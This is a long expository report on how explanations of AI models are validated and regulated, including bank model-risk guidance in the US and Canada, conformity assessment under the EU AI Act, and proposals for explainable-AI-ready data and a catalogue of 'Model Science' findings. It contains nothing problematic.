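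The change also removed more specific advice. In its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC withdrew its model risk handbook for examiners. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, the handbook had called for a judgement on whether a hard-to-evaluate model was explainable enough for its use. The OCC also withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models, which included an appendix on compliance. Lenders must still give applicants reasons, because a statute requires it, but examiners now have less guidance connecting that duty to model risk management.

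The agencies left generative AI and agentic AI, which can take actions by itself, out of the guidance, saying that both are new and changing quickly. The guidance still covers an ordinary neural network that scores loan applications. But if a bank uses a language model to turn the score's main factors into a letter giving the reasons, the guidance does not cover the language model, and the bank would have to decide for itself how to check the letters.

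Later in 2026, the OCC (2026) issued a separate framework for its examiners, aimed mainly at these newer systems, which it calls "Super Intelligence", its new term for AI. The framework covers credit decisions and suggests stricter controls for systems whose failure would do more damage, however simple the technology. It gives examiners points to consider and does not create a separate category of risk.

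Banking regulators were already asking about AI during routine examinations by June 2026, PYMNTS reported in *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), citing Reuters. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reported that in September the umbrella group for state regulators, who supervise about 79% of American banks, published questions and risk tiers that examiners may use.

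### Canada's guideline

Canada has chosen broader coverage. *Guideline E-23* (2025), issued by the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), takes effect on 1 May 2027 and applies to the banks, insurers and other financial institutions that OSFI supervises at the federal level. OSFI explains in its *Backgrounder* that the guideline covers every type of model, including generative AI, and prohibits none.

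After institutions asked for more guidance on explainability, OSFI added it throughout the guideline. When a firm plans an AI model, it should consider how explainable the model needs to be. During development it sets explainability requirements, which can depend on the model's purpose, its autonomy, the law and the possible effect on customers. Reviewers independent of the developers may then evaluate whether the outputs are explainable enough for the intended use. When the firm deploys the model, it reviews the requirements again and gives explanations to the people who need them.

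| | US guidance, 2011 | US guidance, 2026 | Canadian guideline, from 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who validates | Generally people who neither built nor use the model | People independent enough to be objective | Reviewers independent of development |
| How often | Review at least once a year | Depends on the model | Depends on the model's risk rating and on changes |
| Explainability | Not a separate requirement | One optional way to assess the design | Considered from planning to deployment |
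| Generative AI | Not addressed | Excluded | Covered |

This makes it harder for a Canadian bank to overlook the subject. But OSFI doesn't specify a test or a pass mark, and a reviewer could accept a clear SHAP chart without asking whether it reflects the model. A bank may also approve a model with known weaknesses if it has other safeguards or can justify the model's use.

### Testing outcomes instead of explanations

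Supervisors have a reason not to always insist on explanations. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, whose views are their own and not those of the BIS, point out that methods such as SHAP and LIME can be unfaithful and unstable. Strict explainability rules would therefore give limited assurance, and could also keep banks from using models that manage risk better.

They propose that supervisors sometimes allow a complex model that falls slightly short of the explainability standard. The model would have to perform clearly and significantly better than simpler ones, and supervisors would consider how risky its use is. To compensate, the bank would need to test frequently whether the outputs stay stable, perhaps using third parties. It would also need monitoring, better control of data, human oversight and a mechanism that automatically stops the model in extreme situations. When complex models determine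 how much capital a bank must hold, supervisors could restrict them to certain loans or set a stricter minimum for the result.

This argument is good where the main danger is a loss to the bank. A supervisor who wants to know whether the bank has set aside enough money for defaults can learn more from comparing predicted with actual defaults than from a chart of important features. The bank can also do this without trusting any explanation method.

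The argument is much weaker for refused applicants. Suppose a bank receives 1,000 applications and rejects 400. It will learn whether the 600 borrowers repay, but never whether the other 400 would have. Outcomes analysis is therefore least informative about the decisions that applicants contest. The bank could lend to a small random sample of people whom the model would refuse, but this costs money and would show only how often the model is wrong. The results wouldn't show why the model refused a particular person, or whether it used postcode as a stand-in for race.

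Pérez-Cruz and colleagues partly allow for this by expecting higher standards of explainability where customers are likely to need an explanation. They also note that existing guidance on models does not explicitly cover a firm's responsibility to the customers affected, and they want supervisors to add it. In the EU, a supervisor's waiver would not release a bank from its duty under the GDPR in any case, because the Court of Justice does not accept a model's complexity as an excuse.

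### Comparing the letter with the model

A bank's letter might give existing debt as the main reason for a refusal when the model mainly responded to the applicant's postcode. A court reading the letter would find a short, clear reason, and a validator examining the model would find that it predicts defaults well and that its outputs are stable. They would find the error only if somebody compared the letter with the model, which neither the judgment nor the American guidance specifically requires.

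Research from 2026 helps explain why better wording would not close this gap. *Bridging the Disciplinary Gap in Explainable AI* treats legal compliance as something institutions achieve, partly by relying on faithful explanations. Hinns and colleagues showed that even true explanations can mislead. A statement of the kind the Court of Justice suggested could truthfully name changes to an applicant's income, job and age, and still hide that her gender affected the decision.

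A bank's validators can get the refusal letters, the model and the applicants' data, so they could test the letters as well as the model. For a sample of refusals, they could replace the applicant's value for the factor cited in the letter with a typical successful applicant's value and record how much the score rises, then do the same for factors the letter omits. If a letter cites debt but changing the postcode raises the score more, the letter has probably omitted a principal reason. The validators should also change related factors together, because changing one at a time can miss factors that substitute for each other.

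Supervisors could ask for the results or rerun part of the sample themselves. They may also get new tools for examining models. A&O Shearman's *BIS Innovation Hub launches Project Noor to explain AI models* (2025) describes prototypes that the BIS is developing with the Hong Kong Monetary Authority and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority to translate a model's logic for supervisors. Those translations, like the bank's letters, would need to be compared with the model.

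## Conformity assessment and standards under the EU AI Act

Bank supervisors mostly examine models that are already in use. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, also requires a check before a high-risk system goes on sale, and it covers many sectors. In this check, called conformity assessment, the provider shows that the system meets the Act's requirements. Some high-risk systems serve the sensitive purposes listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, education and credit assessment. Others are products, or safety components of products, that need outside approval under laws listed in Annex I, as many medical devices do.

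### What the Act requires of explanations

*Article 13*, in the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use them, to interpret their output and use it appropriately. Providers must also supply "concise, complete, correct and clear" instructions. Where applicable, these describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output.

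A provider therefore doesn't have to build in feature attributions. If it does, it has to describe them in the instructions. The instructions must be "correct", but this requirement doesn't cover each explanation the system later produces. The provider must also state in the instructions how accurate the system is and by which metric, but it doesn't have to state how faithful the system's explanations are.

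One can still argue that false attributions breach Article 13. An employer who thinks a low score reflects an applicant's lack of experience, when it reflects a gap in employment, can't interpret the score properly. This reading is sensible, but somebody would first have to show that the attributions are false, and the article sets out no test for that. *Transparency and Provision of Information*, an engineering guide for providers from the appliedAI Institute, says that explainability techniques directly supply the information Article 13 requires, but this is true only if the techniques are faithful to the model.

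The provider must also write technical documentation, and *Annex IV* lists its minimum contents. The documentation must assess which technical measures deployers need to interpret the system's outputs (see the extract published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). The annex also requires test reports and the metrics used to measure compliance. A faithfulness score would fit well among these metrics, but the annex doesn't mention one.

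*Article 86* applies when a deployer uses the output of an Annex III system, other than one for critical infrastructure, to make a decision that significantly harms someone's interests. That person can demand that the deployer give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. In hiring, the deployer is the employer. Employers usually know only what the provider's software displays, so they will probably pass on any error in the attributions.

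Article 86 applies only where no other EU law already grants the right. The GDPR does so for decisions made solely by automated means, as in the *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* case. Article 86 therefore mainly extends the right to decisions that a person makes with a system's help, such as a recruiter's choice from a ranked list. According to an article from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, the practical effect of Article 86 may be limited, partly because the GDPR right overshadows it.

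### Which duties apply now

In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed most of the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems but left the wording of Articles 13 and 86 unchanged.

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Designation of notified bodies, the outside assessors | 2 August 2025 |
| Powers of market surveillance authorities (Article 74) | 2 August 2026 |
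| Conformity assessment procedures (Article 43) | 2 August 2026 |
| Right to an explanation (Article 86) | 2 August 2026 |
| Interpretable outputs (Article 13), technical documentation (Article 11) and deployers' duties (Article 26) | 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, 2 August 2028 for Annex I products |

The right to an explanation in Article 86 is currently weaker than its start date suggests, because it covers only high-risk systems and the Omnibus postponed the article that defines which systems are high-risk. The Omnibus also exempts systems that reach the market before the high-risk rules apply, unless their design later changes significantly. Every hiring tool now on sale seems to fall under that exemption. An applicant rejected in December 2026 therefore can't count on Article 86, although the official text leaves some room to dispute this.

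Under the exemption, a provider that sells the first copy of a hiring tool in November 2027 can keep selling the same design without ever meeting Article 13. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030.

The European Union said it delayed the rules mainly because the technical standards and the national authorities were not ready on time. Applying the rules without them would have raised companies' costs considerably.

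### The provider's own assessment

For Annex III uses other than biometrics, *Article 43* prescribes internal control, in which no outside body takes part. Under *Annex VI*, the provider carries out three checks:

1. It verifies that its quality management system, the set of procedures by which it designs, tests and monitors its products, meets the Act's requirements.
2. It examines the technical documentation to assess whether the AI system meets the requirements, including Article 13.
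3. It verifies that the design process and the plan for monitoring the system after sale match the documentation.

The provider then signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark, which indicates that a product meets EU rules. All three checks rely on the provider's own records, and none requires a new test of the system. If the documentation describes the attributions and contains no evidence against them, the provider will find no problem with them.

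Many providers will also build on a model from another company. The Omnibus says that the two companies must agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs to comply. Without access to the weights, for instance, the provider of a hiring tool couldn't run the test with random weights on its own product. (Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model.)

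### When an outside body takes part

A notified body is an organisation that a national authority has approved to assess products. To become one, an organisation applies to its country's notifying authority, normally with a certificate from the national accreditation body confirming that it is independent and competent. The authority then notifies the Commission and the other member states.

The notification also states which kinds of system the body may assess, using a list of codes that the Omnibus added. The codes cover the product concerned, three kinds of biometric system, and technologies such as AI that processes structured data, text or images. No code covers explanations, so a provider can't tell from the codes which bodies know how to test them.

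Outside assessment is compulsory in few cases. The provider of a biometric system can choose internal control if it has fully applied the relevant harmonised standards, and otherwise needs assessment by a notified body. For a regulated product, the provider follows the procedure in that product's own law. X-ray software that displays heat maps will usually get an outside assessment because medical device law already requires one, but a hiring tool that displays attributions will not.

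Under *Annex VII*, the notified body examines the documentation and can get full access to the training and testing data. It may ask the provider for more evidence or further tests, and it must run adequate tests itself if the provider's tests don't satisfy it. It can examine the trained model, including its parameters, only on a reasoned request and after all other reasonable means have failed.

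This order suits some tests of explanations better than others. A notified body could use the data to check whether an important feature is a suppressor variable. For removal tests, it would only need to send altered inputs to the system. Randomising the weights requires access to the model itself, so the body would first have to show that nothing else was enough.

### After the system is on the market

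Market surveillance authorities are public bodies that check products already on sale. Each member state designates its own. The financial supervisor normally fills this role for AI that banks use in their financial services. *Article 74* gives these authorities full access to the documentation and data sets they need for their work. They can see the source code only if they need it to assess conformity and if tests based on the data and documentation have proved insufficient.

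The EU's general law on market surveillance also lets authorities acquire a product under a cover identity and examine it. An authority posing as an ordinary employer would see the same attributions as other employers, so a dishonest provider couldn't behave well only for the audit.

Anyone with grounds to believe a company has broken the Act can complain to the authority, as the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* explains. Public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can obtain the documentation through the authority. If the documentation isn't enough to determine whether someone's rights were infringed, these bodies can ask the authority to organise a test of the system.

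The Commission's AI Office, instead of national authorities, supervises most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. If the developer of a large language model sold a hiring tool built on that model, the AI Office would supervise the tool. The Office may order the provider to give access to the system and explain it, and may appoint independent experts.

These powers have existed in law since August 2026. In practice, enforcement can start only once a member state has set up its authority, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026).

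### What a harmonised standard does

The Act's requirements are broad, and technical standards are supposed to turn them into specific instructions. The Commission asks the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC to write a standard. Once the standard is listed in the EU's Official Journal, it is a harmonised standard, and a system that conforms to it is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers. A provider may use another method, but then has to demonstrate compliance without the presumption. An authority that doubts a system covered by the presumption has to show what is wrong with it.

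The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, describes the delays to the standards. The Commission requested the standards in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and then an extended one of August 2025. In October 2026 they published a standard on quality management systems, and the others were still in development. A quality management standard can require a provider to have a testing procedure, but following the procedure doesn't show that the attributions are right.

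The standard most relevant to Article 13 is meant to cover logging, transparency and human oversight, and it is among those still in development. Europe therefore has no finished standard with a test or threshold for the faithfulness of explanations, and following the draft does not yet create a presumption of conformity.

In 2025, the international standards organisations ISO and IEC published a technical specification on explainability, ISO/IEC TS 6254. Its stated scope is to describe methods that can meet different people's objectives for explainability, and to advise on which method suits which objective over a system's life. This gives companies a shared vocabulary and a process for choosing a method. But the specification sets no minimum level of faithfulness, so a provider could follow it carefully, choose SHAP for good reasons, and still supply explanations that attribute an output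 to the wrong feature. It also isn't a harmonised standard, so following it creates no presumption of conformity with the Act.

Writing a threshold into the European standard would be difficult. The score on a removal test depends on the value that replaces the removed inputs, so a standard that let providers choose this value would let them report their best score. A standard that prescribed a single test would give providers a reason to design methods to pass it, as researchers did with the test on random weights. A poor test in the standard would be worse than an ordinary mistake, because a provider that followed the rules and passed would be presumed to conform, and an authority would have to overcome that presumption.

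### A hiring tool with wrong attributions

Suppose an employer buys a tool that scores job applicants out of 100 and shows recruiters the main reasons for each score. Recruiters read only applications that score at least 65. One applicant scores 58. According to the tool's explanation, her short experience lowered her score by 12 points and a two-year gap in employment lowered it by 1. But the same application would score 73 without the gap, and only 59 with the gap and several more years of experience. (These numbers are invented.) The gap is why recruiters didn't read her application, and such gaps are more common among women who have cared for children.

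Assume that the high-risk rules already apply to the tool:

| Who | What could reveal the error | Whether the Act makes them look |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's developers | Changing the gap in test applications | They must test the system, but no rule names a test of its explanations |
| Provider's internal control | A test report that contradicts the attributions | Only if the developers produced such a report |
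| Notified body | Its own tests | No, because hiring tools don't need one |
| Employer | Entering the application again without the gap | It must monitor the tool, but on the basis of the provider's instructions |
| Applicant | Comparing her explanation with those of many others | No |
| Market surveillance authority | Documents, data and its own tests | It may look, but has no duty to test every tool |

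The provider's developers have the first chance to find the error, and it would take them a few minutes. If they don't check, the Act gives nobody else a reason to check before the tool goes on sale.

The employer could find the error just as easily, but "short experience" is a believable reason for a low score. The applicant is in a worse position. Deployers must tell people that they use a high-risk system in decisions about them, as the law firm Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers* notes, so she would know about the tool and could ask for an explanation. But she would get the same believable reason, which would give her no grounds for a complaint and might lead her to spend a year gaining experience that would raise her score by one point.

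Someone would more likely discover the false attributions after noticing a pattern in an employer's decisions. An equality body might notice that the employer rarely interviews women with career gaps, obtain the documentation and ask for a test. The testers would be looking for discrimination, and would find the false attributions only because they compared them with the tool's behaviour. If the attributions were wrong about something harmless, such as the relative weight of two qualifications, probably nobody would find out.

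### Self-assessment or outside testing

One argument for self-assessment is that it takes less money and time. A provider that needs a notified body has to pay its fees, wait for its decision, and have the system assessed again after every substantial modification. This would burden small companies most. There may also be too few competent notified bodies. The Commission can extend outside assessment to hiring tools and the other Annex III uses without a new law, but it must first consider whether the notified bodies have the capacity.

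Supporters of self-assessment can also argue that the science is unsettled. If two notified bodies can reach opposite verdicts on the same attributions by choosing different replacement values, a provider has good reason to object to either verdict. The provider's developers also have better access to the model than any outsider.

The provider benefits from a favourable result and can document whichever method and metric look best. Its customer may not object, because an employer facing a discrimination claim, for example, would rather not have an explanation that helps the applicant.

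The immaturity of the metrics is a good argument against a fixed pass mark but a weaker one against outside testing. An explanation would fail on any reasonable metric if it gave 1 point to a factor that shifts the model's output by 15 points when changed, and 12 points to a factor that shifts it by 1. A tester can find such errors with ordinary queries, without settling which metric is best.

Sending hiring tools to notified bodies might not catch inaccurate explanations, though. A notified body starts from the provider's documentation, and if that contains no test of the attributions, the body has to think to request one. Market surveillance authorities could do more with less money by using their existing powers to buy a few popular tools each year, alter applications and compare the changes in score with the stated reasons.

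### The debate over lighter rules

The 2026 reform kept the wording of the duties to explain but delayed them and added some exceptions. Small, medium-sized and slightly larger companies may use a simplified form for their technical documentation, which notified bodies must accept. The Commission has not said in the Omnibus how much of the evidence on interpretation the form will still require. By August 2027, the Commission must specify where Article 13 and other requirements can be limited for Annex I products because another EU law gives at least equal protection. Such a limit would do no harm for a medical device if the rules for that device already require tested explanations, but a general rule about clear instructions would be a poor replacement.

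Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act's demands on high-risk systems are excessive and that the Omnibus made mostly cosmetic changes and bought the EU time. The point about timing is hard to dispute. The Omnibus did not change the text of Article 13, so providers that found it vague still have to interpret the same wording.

Consumer groups have the opposite worry. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, campaigned for the right in Article 86 and insists in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. A clear but false explanation fails that standard, because the applicant in the example would challenge the assessment of her experience instead of the gap.

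Neither side's preferred change would establish whether the attributions are correct. Cutting the duties would save companies work but remove the legal reason to test. A stronger right to an explanation would produce more letters based on the same untested software. CEN and CENELEC, which have already missed two deadlines, must finish the transparency standard by December 2027 if hiring tools are to have one when Article 13 starts to apply.

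## The proposal for explainable-AI-ready data and models

Anyone who tests an explanation, whether a notified body or an outside researcher, first needs to know which data trained the model, which version produced the output, and which settings the explanation method used. A group of researchers, many of them from materials science and engineering, wants data and models to include this information from the start, which would make them "explainable-AI-ready" (XAIR). In 2024 the group held a workshop to prepare a "XAIR validation infrastructure". The name is ambitious, since the group's plans so far deal mainly with documentation rather than tests.

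### From FAIR to XAIR

The proposal builds on the FAIR principles of 2016, under which scientific data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. Horsch (2024), in *Moving from FAIR data principles to XAIR*, lists the requirements, which are roughly these:

- Findable: the data have a permanent identifier and appear in a searchable catalogue with their metadata, which is information about the data.
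- Accessible: a user can retrieve the data through a standard, open protocol, logging in if necessary. The metadata stay available even if the data disappear.
- Interoperable: the metadata use a formal language and shared vocabularies, so that software from different organisations can combine them.
- Reusable: the data come with a licence, a detailed account of their origin (their provenance) and whatever documentation their field expects.

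Faulty measurements can meet all of these requirements. In addition, the principles were written for data, and *FAIR for AI* (2022) describes how researchers later had to reinterpret them for software and AI models.

*European standardization efforts from FAIR toward explainable-AI-ready data documentation in materials modelling* (Horsch, Schembera and Preisig, 2023) examines three agreements on documenting materials models and experiments, reached in workshops of the standards body CEN. It identifies gaps where the documentation should show why, and how far, a claim counts as knowledge. According to *Data, Information, Knowledge, Wisdom, and Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schembera, 2025), FAIR turns data into information, which XAIR turns into knowledge. The number 31 is data. "Cell 204 has a resistance of 31 milliohms" is information, and it becomes knowledge once there is good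 reason to think the instrument was accurate.

Horsch calls the additional information epistemic metadata. It records what someone claims, where the data and the claim come from, what people have said about the claim's validity, and why anyone should accept it.

In the position paper *Exploration of core concepts required for mid- and domain-level ontology development*, Horsch, Chiacchiera and colleagues (2024) call data and models explainable-AI-ready (XAIR) to the degree that their metadata help people make the best use of explainable techniques. These techniques include SHAP and LIME, but also logical proofs and physics-based simulations. Both a technique's input data and its results would need documentation.

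### The working group and its output

The Knowledge Graph Alliance, which grew out of an EU project on industrial data, set up a working group on XAIR principles in March 2024. (A knowledge graph is a database that stores facts as linked statements.) Its plan runs for 40 months:

| Due | Planned output |
|---|---|
| December 2024 | Summary of the core concepts |
| June 2025 | Request for comments on working definitions |
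| December 2025 | Request for comments on the XAIR principles |
| December 2026 | Stable ontologies |
| June 2027 | Plan for the future and for governing the ontologies |

An ontology is a formal vocabulary that defines concepts and their relations in a form software can process. The group already had one for epistemic metadata but considered it too broad and too philosophical for most users, so it is splitting that ontology into small modules, each with at most three levels of concepts. XAIR status would not require using these ontologies.

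Two EU-funded projects, AI4Work and BatCAT, organised the workshop in Kaiserslautern, Germany, on 11 December 2024. Al Machot, Scholze and Horsch (2025) edited the proceedings, *Designing the Conceptual Landscape for a XAIR Validation Infrastructure*. The 193-page book includes the planned summary of core concepts, a chapter on designing validation systems and another on monitoring battery health.

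The later paper *Making Mathematical Knowledge Explainable, Accessible and Interoperable Through Large Language Model Integration* (Range, Schembera and Göddeke, 2026) shows what an XAIR resource might look like. It describes MathModDB, a database that held 229 mathematical models in July 2026. An entry can include a model's equations, assumptions, the conditions under which it holds and links to proofs. In one demonstration, a language model used the description of a data set on an enzyme reaction to find a matching type of model in the database. A scientist could then check whether the experiment met that model's assumptions.

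### Reliance, trust and reliability

Horsch and colleagues define some everyday words precisely, because the people who write the records have to agree on what they are recording. Suppose a manufacturer uses an AI model to predict which new battery cells will fail early, and sells only the others. The manufacturer relies on the model, because it acts as if the predictions were true and will sell bad cells if they are not. In the formal definition, agent $A$ relies on $B$ about a subject $q$ if $A$ acts as though it knew this rule:

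$$\Box_{\ell}\ \forall c\,\bigl[(c \text{ is about } q \,\wedge\, B \text{ asserts } c) \rightarrow c\bigr]$$

In words, the rule is that whatever $B$ asserts about $q$ is true. The box means "necessarily", and $\ell$ sets how strictly the rule must hold, for example by allowing one wrong prediction in ten. $B$ is reliable about $q$ if the rule is true, whether or not anybody knows it. When $A$ relies on $B$, the reliance is grounded in knowledge if $A$ knows that the rule is true, and is trust otherwise.

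By this definition, a manufacturer that tests the model thoroughly still relies on it but no longer has to trust it. This is an odd use of the word, and it doesn't match questionnaire answers in user studies, where people tend to report more trust as they become more confident. But the definition gives a validator two clear questions to ask about any model: is the rule true, and what evidence does the user have for it?

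Horsch and colleagues conclude that the metadata must document three kinds of grounds:

| Grounds for | Question | Possible entry for the battery model |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Why does this claim count as knowledge? | Calibrated instruments and an accepted test procedure |
| Reliance | What does the user know that justifies acting on the model? | Results on cells that the model had not seen |
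| Trust | Why accept what the user has not verified? | The supplier's record with earlier models |

In the proposal, an explanation is anything that provides grounds for trust. This covers much more than accounts of why a model gave an output, since even a supplier's good reputation could qualify. A record could therefore have an entry under every heading and still contain no faithful explanation of the model.

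The grounds can also be weak. Horsch gives an example from molecular simulation, where programs save time by ignoring the forces between molecules farther apart than a cutoff distance. Two researchers justified their cutoff of roughly 5.5 molecular diameters by citing three earlier works that had used it, but all three could have made the same mistake. Once the justification is recorded, though, a validator can repeat the simulation with a longer cutoff and see whether the results change.

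### A record for a battery model

A full record for the battery manufacturer might look like this. The factory measures the internal resistance of 2,000 new cells and notes the room temperature each time. It then charges and discharges the cells 500 times to see which ones fail. A model trained on 1,600 of them predicts failure, and the remaining 400 serve as a test. (The example and its numbers are invented.)

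| Entry in the record | What software can check | What a validator can repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Data file, with an identifier and a checksum | The file is available and unchanged | |
| Columns, units and permitted ranges | Each value has the right type and is within range | Measure some cells again |
| Instruments and calibration dates | The certificates exist and are older than the measurements | Calibrate the instruments again |
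| Serial numbers of training and test cells | No cell is on both lists | |
| Accuracy of 91% on the test cells | The figure matches the stored predictions | Run the model on the same cells |
| Retraining gives an accuracy of 89% to 93% | The code and settings are available | Train the model several times |
| SHAP ranks resistance first and room temperature second | The record names the software version and comparison group | Run SHAP again |
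| The model also works at a second factory | | Test cells from that factory |

The automatic checks take little effort and catch many ordinary mistakes. A checksum, for example, is a short code computed from a file, and it almost certainly changes if anyone alters the file. But temperatures recorded by a thermometer that reads three degrees too high would pass every check in the middle column, and only the new measurements in the right-hand column could reveal the error.

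To check a claim by repeating the work, a validator has to know what should stay the same. Horsch therefore removes the details that don't matter from both the process and the result. For the retraining claim, the process $\kappa$ includes the data, code and settings, but not the random seed or the computer. The result $\varphi$ is an accuracy between 89% and 93%, not the exact figure. The reproducibility claim is then

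$$\Box(\varphi \mid \kappa)$$

which means that anyone who carries out $\kappa$ must get $\varphi$. If a second researcher follows the process and gets 84%, the two findings contradict each other. Either the claim is false or something mattered that the record left out, such as a software version.

The permitted range can be too narrow or too wide. If the model's true accuracy is 91%, a test on 400 new cells could by chance give anything from about 88% to 94%, so a claim of exactly 91% would usually fail even though it was true. A manufacturer could also protect itself by claiming an accuracy between 60% and 99%, which hardly any repeat test could refute.

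### Unit tests and holistic validation

The workshop's call for papers, *Designing the Conceptual Landscape for a XAIR Validation Infrastructure* (DCLXVI 2024, 2024), lists "holistic validation and unit testing" of models among its core concepts without defining either. In software engineering, a unit test checks one component by itself against a known answer. The battery manufacturer could test the code that converts resistance readings to a standard temperature by entering a reading whose converted value it already knows. Holistic validation would naturally mean judging the whole chain from the instruments to the explanation, for example by checking whether cells fail when the model predicts they will.

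Unit tests and tests of the whole system can each miss faults that the other finds. Suppose a thermometer reads three degrees too high, and an engineer has unknowingly adjusted the conversion code to compensate. The system predicts well until somebody replaces the thermometer, but a unit test would find the fault earlier. Conversely, if one component reports temperatures in Celsius and the next reads them as Fahrenheit, both pass their own tests, and the error appears only when they run together. A useful record would therefore include the results of both kinds of test. Sokol and Vogt's plan to test the parts of an explanation system separately, and then together, follows the same logic.

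*Building trustworthy AI* (Al Machot, Horsch and Ullah, 2025), in the same proceedings, proposes combining a language model with retrieved documents and experts' knowledge, and using formal logic to check the model's output automatically. If an answer follows from rules that experts accept, the derivation is a good reason to believe the answer. The derivation doesn't show why the language model gave that answer, so it can't replace a test of faithfulness.

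### What the proposal leaves open

In 2024, Horsch and colleagues wrote that the requirements for "XAIR status" were still undefined and would be set through community consultations. Their definition also makes readiness a matter of degree, but a status needs a cutoff. Range and colleagues call MathModDB XAIR-compliant because of the kind of metadata it stores, but they name neither a list of criteria nor a body that checked it. They also write that its search results need further processing to be fully XAIR. One of the paper's authors, Schembera, belongs to the working group, so the claim of compliance is a self-assessment.

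The group has not said who would grant the status. A data repository could grant it cheaply when researchers upload their files, but would probably check only the format. An accredited laboratory could repeat measurements, but somebody would have to pay for this. So far the money has come from temporary research grants, mainly from the EU and the German Research Foundation. Governance is the last item in the work plan and covers only the ontologies.

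Detailed records also take a lot of work to write. Horsch criticises one of the earlier CEN agreements for demanding unrealistic detail and producing documents of little use. In a trial of epistemic metadata, researchers discussed only two claims from each of six papers with the papers' authors. A company with hundreds of models would need a much faster procedure.

The hardest open question is how anyone would check that the records match what was actually done. A manufacturer could run SHAP with ten comparison groups and document only the most convenient result, just as a lender can cherry-pick counterfactuals. To prevent this, an outsider would need a way to confirm that the manufacturer committed to the recorded settings before it saw any explanations.

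### Systems that already produce records

Other projects have got further with parts of this proposal. *FAIRSCAPE* (2025) describes free software for biomedical research that generates provenance graphs, which link each data set to the software and computations that produced it. The software also writes data dictionaries and checks uploaded data against them. In the battery example, it would cover the rows about the data but not those about the model and its explanation, because it documents what happens before training. Its developers call the result explainable-AI metadata, which is accurate only in the sense that later explanations depend on the data.

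FAIR² adds rules for responsible AI to the original FAIR principles. *From FAIR to FAIR²*, in which Gonzalez and Hill present the scheme on behalf of its developers, describes how software validates the metadata against fixed patterns and how each curated data set receives a certification, an article and an interactive website. FAIR² therefore has something like the status that XAIR lacks. But the paper mentions no independent certifier, and the certificate covers a data set, not an explanation of a model.

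The most detailed criteria come from ecology. Campolongo, Sokol and colleagues (2026), in *From FAIR to AI-FAIR*, drew up a checklist with scientists who collect and use data on wildlife and plants. It covers the data's structure, scientific meaning, provenance and rules of use. An AI agent reads a data set's metadata and rates each item as met, partly met, not met or not applicable. Ordinary code then averages the ratings, so the language model doesn't choose the final score. The agent also records its evidence so that a person can review each rating.

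This would suit XAIR well, but it has two weaknesses. An average can hide a serious gap. A data set that meets nine of ten scientific items scores high even if the missing item is how the instruments were calibrated. The agent also rates whether a description exists and is complete, not whether it is true. Campolongo and colleagues themselves warn that structural metadata do not establish scientific validity.

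None of these schemes documents the tests of explanations. *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (2026) proposes a standard form for documenting them. Researchers who introduce a metric would have to state which quality it measures and whether they validated it with technical proxies, ordinary users or experts at work. If the battery record linked each faithfulness score to such a card, a reader could see that a removal test does not measure whether engineers understand the explanation.

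### The call for a "Model Science"

In *The Case for Model Science*, Biecek, Longo and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should study individual trained models as closely as doctors study unusual patients. They say researchers abandon a model once a newer one beats it on benchmarks, even if millions of people still use the old one. Findings about models are scattered across papers, blog posts and internal documents. They propose an infrastructure with three catalogues, for data sets, models and findings.

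The catalogue of models would record which models derive from which others. If an auditor found that an image model relied on watermarks, users of every model derived from it would know to check for the same fault. Each entry in the catalogue of findings would describe one finding about one version of a model and include the material needed to reproduce the finding.

Biecek and colleagues are more specific about institutions than the XAIR group. They want a non-profit consortium, independent of any single commercial laboratory, to run the catalogue of findings. Contributions would go through several levels of verification. The consortium would need funding for many years, because the catalogue would quickly go out of date. It would also need a procedure for handling findings that are dangerous to publish, such as ways around a model's safeguards. The precedent they cite is MITRE ATT&CK, a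 public catalogue of techniques used in cyberattacks that has become an industry standard.

That precedent is encouraging, but security staff can often confirm an attack by watching it work. Findings about why a model behaves as it does are harder to confirm, and Biecek and colleagues accept that verifying explanations is an open problem. Neuronpedia, one of their examples of existing infrastructure, lets researchers share descriptions of the components that sparse autoencoders find. Heap and colleagues showed that such descriptions can score well even for networks with random weights. Without null tests, a shared catalogue could spread meaningless findings faster.

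Biecek and colleagues want the existing communities to share vocabulary, standards and meetings, not to merge. This is their reply to researchers who may object that the communities work well separately and that a merger is premature. The reply seems reasonable, though like the XAIR group they have yet to find someone to run and pay for the central catalogue.

### Accurate records of a false explanation

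A record can be complete and correct while the explanation in it misleads. In the battery example, SHAP ranks room temperature second, but the model uses it only to correct a cell's resistance reading, which falls when the cell is warm. This makes room temperature a suppressor variable. An engineer who sees the ranking might conclude that warm rooms damage the cells, and pay for better cooling. The file is unchanged, the instruments are calibrated, and everyone who repeats the SHAP calculation gets the same ranking, so the manufacturer could earn any certificate based on these checks and still waste money on cooling.

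So documentation can't validate the explanation by itself, but it lets a validator find the error. The record shows that workers measured each cell at whatever temperature the room was, which is a reason for suspicion. The validator can then use the recorded outcomes to run the earlier check for suppressors, and would find that temperature is unrelated to failure even though it improves the predictions.

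The same record supports most of the other tests. A validator can use the recorded architecture to build random networks for comparison. They can also replace SHAP's recorded comparison group with another one and see whether the ranking changes. If the factory later discovers that its thermometer was faulty for a month, it can trace which measurements were wrong, which models it trained on them, and which customers received explanations from those models.
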